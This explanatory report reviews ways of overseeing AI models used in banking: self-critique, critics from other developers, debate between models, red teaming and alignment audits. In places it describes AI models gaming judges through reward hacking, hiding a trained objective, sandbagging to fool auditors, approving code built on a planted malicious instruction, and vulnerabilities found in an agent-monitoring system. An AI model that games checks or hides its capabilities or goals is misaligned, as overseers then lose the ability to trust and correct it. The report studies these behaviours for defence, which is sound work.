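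Forecasts matter most to a lender. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If one model is too optimistic about a borrower, a second model is likely to be too, but a second loan officer might disagree.

### Models that review their own work

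The easiest critic to use is the model that wrote the answer. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote code and rated whether it was correct. When a model rated the code in a fresh conversation, it rated working code above broken code in 99 per cent of random pairs. The figure fell to 92 per cent when the model rated the code as a follow-up to writing it, and to 89 per cent when it wrote and rated the code in the same reply. The models mostly overrated their broken code. In one test, this bias made a model five times more likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files.

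The bias appeared when the code was in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference by itself, and extra reasoning did not reliably remove the bias. The effect was much weaker on code from other sources, so a bank that tests a self-reviewing model on prepared examples may miss the problem. Starting a new conversation for each review is an easy precaution.

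A model that checks its own answer in a new conversation still has the same knowledge it had when it answered. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models judge answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had written each answer. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even after adjusting for how lenient it was and how easily each model's errors were accepted overall.

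*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compares models checking their own answers with models checking each other's, using 37 open models and nine sets of problems. It defines the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and 75 per cent of the answers its checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 points. Gains were smallest when a model checked itself, larger when the checker was another model from the same family, and generally largest when the checker came from a different family. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in their family. Self-checking may add little partly because newer models already check their work as they write.

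Self-review can still help if the review works differently from the first attempt. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes how a checker can compare several attempts at the same task, concentrate on the claims where they differ, and look up a source or redo a calculation. A loan model that wrote a page of reasoning may have referred to the cash flow statement only once. Checking whether one figure matches that statement is a much easier task for the same model.

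### Critics from different developers

Since related models share more errors, an obvious remedy is to use a critic from another company. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same Claude model, in separate conversations, together found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work. The experiment was small, and because the errors were planted, it may understate how much a different model helps with Claude's own errors.

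Among the strongest models, choosing a challenger from a different company gives little protection against shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90 to 91.5 per cent. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3 per cent by themselves on the same items. On a second set of items, about safety, the mixed panel did better than those three. A bank cannot tell in advance which group will do better on its loan files, so it has to measure the accuracy of both.

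Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of them. Any system that picks one of the models' answers must also fail on those problems, however well it picks. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3 per cent, so they understate how often the models all fail together. The 5.2 per cent estimate is rough because it depends on 17 problems.

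This limit does not apply directly to critics, since a critic may notice a false step in a problem it could not solve. But Chen's approach can still help a bank choose critics. The bank can collect recommendations it knows are flawed, run each candidate critic on them, and count the flaws that every critic misses. If five critics together miss 20 of 100 flaws and the best one alone misses 22, the other four catch only two more and are not worth buying.

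### Checks that a computer can run

Ordinary code that recomputes a debt ratio can be wrong, but for different reasons than a language model, and its mistakes are usually easier to find because people can read the code. A bank can write such checks for arithmetic, dates, policy limits and whether a quoted sentence appears in the source document. A language model can help by picking out each claim in a draft and passing it to the right check.

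Suppose, in the earlier example, that 45 of the 100 flaws are wrong calculations, including 35 of the 60 in the shared blind spot, and that code catches all 45. That leaves 25 flaws the critic cannot detect and 30 others, of which it misses 9. The number of undetected flaws falls from 72 to 34, close to the independent critic's result. These numbers are again illustrative, and the benefit depends on how many of the model's flaws a computer can check. Lu and colleagues found that even checking by language models helped most on mathematical and logical tasks, and few of the reasons for refusing a loan are as clear-cut as those.

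Executable checks also depend on a correct specification. A program that correctly compares a firm's debt with last year's limit can approve loans that this year's policy forbids. If a language model writes both the answer and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into each, and the answer will pass. Wen's models learned to write incorrect programs that passed simple tests. Banks should therefore write the checks from the policy before anyone sees the output, and have a second person review them.

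Formal proof is the strictest kind of check. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the model. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. The specialists who translated theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics* into formal statements got some of them wrong, and a proof of the wrong statement is no use. A bank could hope to prove that a payment system never exceeds a limit, but it could not prove that a borrower is trustworthy.

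### Incentives, competence and influence

A critique model's **competence** can be high. In 2024, CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than experienced contractors did, and models have improved a lot since. But the evidence is much stronger for code than for bank work, and a critic without access to a bank's policies cannot detect when a recommendation breaks them. A critic may also score far higher on planted bugs than on real ones, so a bank should also test it on mistakes the bank's own model has made.

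**Incentives** depend on training. A critic model has no bonus or colleagues to worry about, so it doesn't face the pressures that JPMorgan's reviewers did, but it tends to do whatever its training rewarded. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among its planted bugs. A critic trained on human ratings may learn to write complaints that sound right, and one trained to avoid false alarms will leave out real doubts. The company that trains the critic makes these choices and may also sell the model under review. A bank can at least ask for the critic's detection and false alarm rates at several settings and choose the setting itself.

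Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model trained to satisfy a reviewer may learn to please that reviewer instead of doing better work. They use a separate, more sensitive checker during training and watch for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks, although they cannot measure this directly. Banks that fine-tune their own models should likewise keep the critic they rely on out of training.

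A critique has **influence** only if a person or a rule acts on it. Anthropic's tool cannot approve a change, and the developer decides what to do with its findings. OpenAI's figure of 52.7 per cent is the kind of evidence the 2011 guidance called for, a record of challenges that led to changes. It cannot show whether authors were right to ignore the other comments, or whether their changes were improvements.

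A bank could give its critic influence by holding back any recommendation with an unresolved serious complaint. A named employee would then have to correct the recommendation or record why the complaint is wrong. Before deciding, the employee could also let the model reply to the critic, which is close to the idea behind debate. Every false alarm would delay a customer, so the bank would need to set the threshold carefully and give the employee time to look at the evidence.

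The rule does nothing about flaws the critic misses. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. In the earlier example, the critic with the shared blind spot would have passed 72 of the 100 flawed answers. A bank that lets its staff skip the answers the critic passes would send all 72 to customers, so staff should keep reading a random sample of the passed answers.

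## Debate between models before a human judge

In a debate, two language models argue for opposing answers and a less expert judge decides between them. A reader may not know enough to tell whether a critic's complaint about a draft is right. Debate adds a second model that can answer the complaint, and the exchange continues until it reaches a point the judge can settle. Debate has helped most in experiments where the debaters could read a document that the judge could not. The gains are smaller and less reliable when the judge has all the information but lacks the skill to assess it.

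### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both models receive a question.
2. Each model states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
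4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model won.
5. The developer trains each model to win as often as possible, and one model's win is the other's loss.

The judge might be told to choose the model that said the most useful true thing. A model can learn the game by playing against a copy of itself, as programs have done with chess and Go. After training, the developer can use the model's answer without a debate, because the model has learned to give answers that would survive one.

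In one example, two models called Alice and Bob advise someone on a vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one model finds no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge only has to follow the line of argument the models treated as decisive, rather than compare everything about the two places.

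Debate depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model that lies will usually lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, so honesty is the best strategy for both. Irving and colleagues treat whether the assumption holds as an empirical question, and the answer may differ between settings. They tested only a simple version with images, in which two programs competed to convince a weak classifier by revealing pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

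### Narrowing a long argument to one step

A debate can settle a long calculation without the judge repeating it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers, but the same method works on a firm's invoices. Suppose a model states that 1,024 invoices add up to $8.2 million, and its opponent says the total is wrong. The first model must then give separate totals for the first 512 invoices and the last 512. If these don't add up to $8.2 million, it loses. If they do, the opponent can be right only if at least one of them is wrong, so it must say which. The first model then splits that group in half, and the process repeats until the models disagree about a single invoice, which the judge can check.

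After ten splits, the models disagree about a single invoice. The judge has to do only ten additions and read that invoice. An opponent that plays well will expose a false total, because every split leaves the error in one half or the other. An opponent that objects to a correct total will lose, because the invoice will match the claimed amount.

Debate is more valuable for claims that need judgment than for sums a computer could check, such as the invoice total, as long as the models can divide those claims into parts. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge who can check only simple steps can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge has to inspect only a tiny part of the transcript, and that this part grows with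 the logarithm of the problem's size. Both results assume ideal debaters and a judge who makes no mistake on the final step, so experiments are needed to show what happens with real debaters and judges.

### Hidden passages and consultancy

To test debate, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge cannot work out alone. Many have used QuALITY, a set of hard reading questions, some about science fiction stories. One debater defends the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Both can read the story, which runs to several thousand words, but the judge sees only their arguments and short quotations that software has verified. General knowledge doesn't help, because the stories are invented. The judge therefore knows less than the debaters, much as a person may know less than the model they supervise.

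Studies usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer that has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval. Because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, debate can beat consultancy without being very good. A judge who answers alone is harder to beat, and one who reads the source is harder still.

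The first experiments found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges one argument for each answer in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). In both experiments, judges did about as well without any arguments. The judges had 90 seconds to skim the story, and Michael and colleagues suspect that the arguments added little to what the judges learned from skimming.

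Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from the judge, who could ask questions and decide when to stop. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Michael and colleagues also ran sessions with GPT-4 as the debater or consultant. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger model debaters. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments, and the most persuasive one went to the judge.

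| Experiment | Debaters or consultant | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human debates were also shorter than human consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4, and revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story. GPT-4 debated poorly, repeating quotations and seldom engaging with its opponent, which probably explains why its debates did not help.

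The wrong verdicts in Michael's human debates had several causes. In 46 per cent of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38 per cent, the judge overlooked a clear argument that the honest debater had made. In a third, the judge stopped too soon, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind. A bank could prevent this by requiring that the other side always get another reply. In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which a rule about timing would not fix.

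Judges in Khan's experiment could also tell fairly well when they were likely to be right. Accuracy rose to 94 per cent when the researchers counted only verdicts given with at least 75 per cent confidence, which covered 65 per cent of the questions. Letting the judge question the debaters made no difference.

Khan and colleagues caution that their result depends on the verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and the judge could not detect it. A bank would therefore need software that checks each quotation against the borrower's file before the judge sees it.

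### When the judge lacks skill rather than information

Hiding the story from the judge is a poor model of much bank work, because a loan officer can usually open the file. The officer is more likely to lack the skill to judge a complicated cash flow forecast. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations on nine tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were also language models, most of them weaker.

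Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. On tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat judges who answered alone, except for the weakest judge. But judges who read the article did best. On mathematics, logic and science questions with nothing hidden, debate gave little or no improvement over letting the judge answer alone. If a loan officer has time to read the file, reading it is probably better than having two models argue about it.

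Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use a model. In consultancy, the adviser convinced the judges about as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right. When there was an opponent, the judges rejected far more of the wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate works when nothing is hidden. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Elasky and colleagues scored the verdicts by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. Debate improved the score over consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge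 and made no difference in the other two. In one of the three, the gain fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, with little change in how many correct ones they rejected. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic had spoken. Five pairings are too few to support a general rule, but a bank could measure both conditions before paying for debates.

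Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first assessment, so a bank that wants help with individual outputs may get most of that benefit from a single critique. The later rounds matter more in theory, because narrowing the dispute requires them.

### Disputed facts and mistaken beliefs

Judges in the story experiments started with no opinion, whereas a loan officer may already be sure that restaurants are bad risks. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Before and after a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o, they judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones.

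Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while under consultancy it fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. People with mainstream views ended about 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but for sceptics the difference was only 4.7 points and could have been due to chance. Consultancy did the most damage when a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. About half of those judges gave up their answer.

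*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no hidden document. Human judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, while those in consultancy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

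This is some of the best evidence that debate helps people who lack expertise, but the improvement is less impressive than it looks. The judges started out below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so some would have improved just by changing their minds at random, and they finished less than 8 points above it. Majority votes did better, rising from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

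In the same study, debate had mixed results for model judges. When Carro and colleagues gave the models no particular beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. A bank that replaces the human judge with a small, cheap model to save labour could therefore make worse decisions.

### Whether judges reward truth or persuasion

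Debate rewards a model for convincing the judge, so it rewards telling the truth only if judges can recognise the truth. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other people in 18,978 conversations. The models were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000.

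Both sides in a debate can be persuasive, so greater persuasiveness helps the judge only if it helps the side with the right answer more. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate. On a wider range of tasks, Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters improved judges' accuracy only slightly.

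*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) is less encouraging. Arguing for the truth rather than a falsehood helped models less than it helped human persuaders. People who were unsure of the answer found the models equally persuasive either way. Unlike a debate, these conversations had no opponent to argue back, but judges who need a debate are usually unsure of the answer too.

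Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether an opponent is enough to protect judges from rhetorical tricks. Each of 369 people read a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Only 30 per cent of the judges identified the side that used one.

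Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six language models, so an average manipulation may have less effect. They also found that judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the speaking order within each never changed, so this difference may reflect the stories more than the order. Judges who explained their verdicts by physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others, which suggests that banks should ask judges to name the document that decided the matter.

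Liu's debaters used tricks because the researchers told them to, but a model might also learn tricks on its own if training rewards winning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy eventually fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one and 77.3 per cent for a model trained with the answer key.

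This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early runs the critic wrote more and more, and won almost every time because the judge favoured longer text. A limit of up to 150 words solved the problem but also prevented the critic from explaining complicated objections. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise traced the models' advantage to the large amount of information they produced quickly. Coached experts could match a model that had to write at human speed and length. A word limit therefore seems a sensible precaution with human judges too, although it does not protect against short, misleading arguments.

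### Obfuscated arguments

The invoice example works because the opponent knows which half contains the error. In debates that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran at OpenAI, mostly about counterintuitive physics problems, debaters often did not know where the error was. As Michael and colleagues describe it, a dishonest debater could make a long argument with many parts. Both sides knew that the conclusion was false, but neither could say with confidence which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

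Suppose a model defends a loan with a forecast that has 100 steps, each of which looks reasonable. The opponent knows from other evidence that the firm will probably fail, so at least one step must be false, but finding it would take more computation than either model has. If only one step is false and the opponent picks a step at random, it has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the error. Otherwise the judge examines a sound step and the dishonest model wins.

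The judge can't solve the problem of obfuscation by rejecting every long argument, because some true conclusions need one. The judge also can't treat the opponent's failure to find a flaw as proof that there is none. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscation to be a significant problem in their debates, where a quotation from the story could often settle the question. Financial forecasts are probably more vulnerable, since they combine many uncertain assumptions that no document can confirm.

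In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras described, in theoretical work, debates in which the side with the right answer can expect to do better even with limited computing time. But this requires a problem that the honest side can work through within the limit, and it cannot do that with an obfuscated argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

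The same three researchers addressed obfuscation in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, and does not have to say which is false. The prover then disputes one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

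In the loan example, the estimator can give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99 per cent. If errors in the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the judge should not accept the forecast. To win, the prover must show that one of the estimates is badly wrong. It can't, because it cannot identify the false step either, and the estimate for each of the 99 true steps is off by only one percentage point.

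One of the guarantee's two main conditions is that the estimator has roughly as much computing power as the prover, so that the prover cannot detect a pattern of errors in the estimates. A prover that could identify the false step without revealing it could exploit an estimator unable to identify that step.

The other condition is that an honest prover must have a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its steps. Suppose all 100 steps are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. The estimator can still put each at 99 per cent, which lowers the conclusion's probability to 37 per cent, and the honest prover has no large error to point to. It would need a different argument, perhaps one with several separate reasons, each sufficient alone. An argument that a loan is safe because the borrower has steady income, good collateral and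 a solvent guarantor might meet this condition, but a ten-year forecast in which each year's figure depends on the previous one probably would not.

These guarantees also apply only to models that play the game close to perfectly. Even if training produces such models, the judge still has to assess the final small claim correctly, and Liu's results suggest that people can be misled about fairly simple evidence.

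### Debaters and bank validators

Debate rewards a model for challenging its opponent, an incentive that bank supervisors find the hardest to secure. A bank's validator may be tired, friendly with the developer or worried about a powerful business unit, whereas a debater does better only by beating its opponent. The same incentive leads the debater to attack a sound recommendation as readily as a flawed one if the rules assign it that side.

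A bank validator can either approve a model or object to it after examining it, so both conclusions are informative. When a debater has to object to everything, the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objected, and only the evidence behind the objection matters. Elasky's version, in which the critic may agree, is therefore closer to bank practice.

Michael and colleagues compare debate with the courts. In the adversarial system of the United States and Britain, each side's lawyer presents the best case for that side. In an inquisitorial system, a neutral magistrate directs the investigation. Critics of the adversarial system complain that the better lawyer may win, and that lawyers hold back evidence to surprise their opponents. Using the same model on both sides removes the difference in skill, though two copies will share many errors. A bank validator resembles the magistrate, but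 a model could fill that role only if its developer had already trained it to seek the truth, which is the problem debate is supposed to solve.

In debate, influence rests with the judge, who can only choose between two answers, while a validator can reject the question. In most of these experiments, one of the two answers was correct by design. But a loan officer who hears one model argue for lending $500,000 and another for refusing may think the bank should lend $200,000 against collateral, and the officer needs the authority to say so.

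A verdict does not correct the model that produced the losing answer unless the developer trains on verdicts, as Kenton and colleagues did in 2026. If a model makes the same mistake about seasonal businesses in 50 debates, the judges may catch it 50 times without anyone changing the prompt or the data. A validator who sees the pattern can order a redesign or forbid the model's use for those businesses. A bank that uses debates should therefore record the point that decided each one and send the records to its validators.

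The time needed to judge debates will limit how often a bank can use them. Rahman's participants took about 11 minutes per session. At that rate, judging debates on all 10,000 sanctions alerts in the earlier example would take about 1,830 hours a month, more than the 1,670 hours analysts would need to review the alerts themselves. Debate makes more sense for a few large decisions with long files, where reading everything would take days and the models can direct the judge to the pages in dispute.

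## Red teams and outside auditors

A red team searches for inputs or conditions that make a model fail, preferably before a customer or an attacker finds them, whereas critique models and debates examine outputs the model has already produced. The US military used the term in the 1960s for people who modelled Soviet behaviour, as Feffer, Sinha and colleagues recount in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), and computer security later adopted it. Outside auditors may run the same kind of tests, but they can also examine a developer's data, training methods and claims about model safety.

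### What a red team's result proves

One failure is enough to prove that a model can fail in that way. If a red team gets a bank's customer service model to reveal another customer's balance, the developers can repeat the test, so the evidence is hard to dismiss even when the red team has little standing in the bank.

A failure found by a red team does not show how often customers will encounter the problem. If the team makes 1,000 attempts and 40 succeed, the 4 per cent success rate applies only to those attempts, and customers rarely write to a bank the way a red team does. The 40 successes may also be variations on one weakness, which a single repair would remove.

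A red team that finds no flaws provides much weaker evidence than one that finds some. If a bank checks a random sample of drafts and finds no flaws, it can set an upper limit on the share of all drafts that are flawed. It cannot do this with 1,000 failed red-team attempts, because they are not a random sample of the model's use and the result depends on the team's skill and where it looked. METR (2026) had a similar problem in June when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, so METR could not use the results to set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

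A bank can roughly estimate how many failures its red teams missed by hiring two teams that work independently. Suppose the first team finds 20 distinct failures, the second finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The first team found 5 of the second team's 15, which suggests that it found about a third of all failures and that there are about 60 in total. Together the teams found 30, so about 30 remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method assumes that every failure is equally easy to find, which is seldom true. Both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of remaining failures too low.

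Even if a red team found every failure, validators would still need to judge whether the model suits its use. A model that summarises contracts might resist every attempt to extract confidential data and still be a poor choice for deciding loans. A red team can supply some of the independent challenge that the OCC lists in its 2026 framework, but somebody else must judge the model's design and compare its outputs with actual outcomes.

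*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teaming used to be a broader exercise in critical thinking about whether a proposed solution is suitable as well as robust, and that AI developers have narrowed it to a hunt for technical vulnerabilities. Microsoft's red team tries to avoid some of this narrowness. Its *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes tests of whole products, not just the models inside them, and advises testers to start from what a system can do and where people will use it. The team also considers users who mean no harm. A bank needs this kind of test because many of its worst outputs will go to customers who asked a reasonable question.

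### How loosely developers use the term

Feffer and colleagues compared six public cases of red teaming, including exercises on GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Some developers looked for a specific danger, such as a threat to national security, while others asked testers to find anything "harmful". Some ran one round, and others used the first results to choose what to test next. The testers were invited experts, paid crowdworkers, conference visitors or other language models.

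These choices affected what the testers found. Crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to the same kinds of failure because those were easy to produce, and they may never have tested risks that took more effort to explore. Experts had more time and chose different risks. A vendor that reports thousands of attempts may therefore have tested fewer kinds of failure than one that reports fifty.

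The developers published specific examples of what had gone wrong in only half of the cases. One released all 38,961 of its testers' attacks. Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming can help a company internally, but they think offering it as the answer to every safety concern comes close to "security theater". Their evidence is from 2023 and earlier and covers only what companies disclosed, so it may understate how thorough the private work was. A bank judging a vendor has the same problem, because it has to rely on the same sort of disclosure.

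One proposal is to give organisers a list of questions to answer instead of a stricter definition of red teaming. Before the exercise, they should state which version of the model they will test, for which risks, and how much risk they would accept. Afterwards, they should report the time and money spent, who is responsible for each repair, and how anyone will check that it works.

The last question is easy to neglect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a report on a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. JPMorgan's model approval failed in 2012 at the same step, confirming that known problems had been fixed.

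### An audit of a model with a hidden objective

Red teams usually cannot calculate their detection rate, because nobody knows how many failures exist. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by building a model with a known fault and asking teams to find it.

They first trained the model on invented documents about reward models, which learn to predict human ratings in RLHF. The documents described 52 supposed errors in these predictions, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate. Then they trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, for example by putting chocolate in unsuitable recipes. Finally, they trained it not to admit what it was doing when asked.

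The model also exploited the five errors that the researchers had held back from the second stage, so it had learned something more general than 47 separate habits. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it had learned that reward models would rate highly, whether or not this helped the user.

Four teams who did not know the objective then had three days to investigate. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. Between them, they questioned the model, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not identify the objective.

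A bank that rents a language model from a vendor is in roughly the same position as the fourth team. Its staff may be as skilled as the vendor's, but they have less to examine. Under the 2011 guidance, competence depends on knowledge and experience. For language models it also depends on access, and the vendor decides how much access a customer gets.

One failed team is weak evidence for this, because the fourth team may have been unlucky or less suited to the task. The experiment also favoured the teams with the training data, because the data contained documents that described the supposed errors in plain language. A fault that arises by accident would probably leave no such description. The teams also examined no sound models, so the exercise could not measure false alarms.

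### Later audit experiments

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken, Rowan Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the same model to audit. The agent identified the hidden objective in 13 per cent of its investigations. When another agent pooled the findings of many investigations, the figure rose to 42 per cent. A bank could run such audits far more often than it could assemble a team of researchers, but even the pooled version missed the objective more than half the time.

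*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, covers more kinds of fault. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and none admits it when asked directly. An investigating agent did best with tools that only exchanged messages with the model, although tools for looking inside the network sometimes helped. This weakens the conclusion that access to the weights is what matters. Models taught their behaviour through invented documents were easier to audit than those taught through examples of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues used invented documents, so their three successful teams may have had a fairly easy case.

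In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor, Sid Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some honest and some that hid their abilities under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably tell them apart. Questioning the models failed because those hiding their abilities imitated a weaker model convincingly. Briefly training a model on a correct example brought out its hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which produced false alarms. This training also requires more access than most customers have.

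The three experiments suggest that access to the weights is useful but does not by itself make an auditor competent. Auditors also need methods that work, and these are still at an early stage. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk about auditing AI companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring the most serious risks and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. A bank's validator, by contrast, has a list of accepted, if imperfect, tests, and a developer who skips one has to explain why.

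### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

An outside auditor can also challenge a company's conclusions about its models. The bank doctrine covers this, since validators examine the developer's assumptions and evidence as well as the model's outputs. In 2026, METR challenged Anthropic's conclusion about whether AI was speeding up the company's own research so much that its safety policy required a different response. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the policy's threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

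In February Anthropic published a risk report concluding that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the report's evidence did not support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing reply as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and later experience with the model supported that view. A reviewer who had checked only the conclusion would have approved the report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published its original review alongside an updated one.

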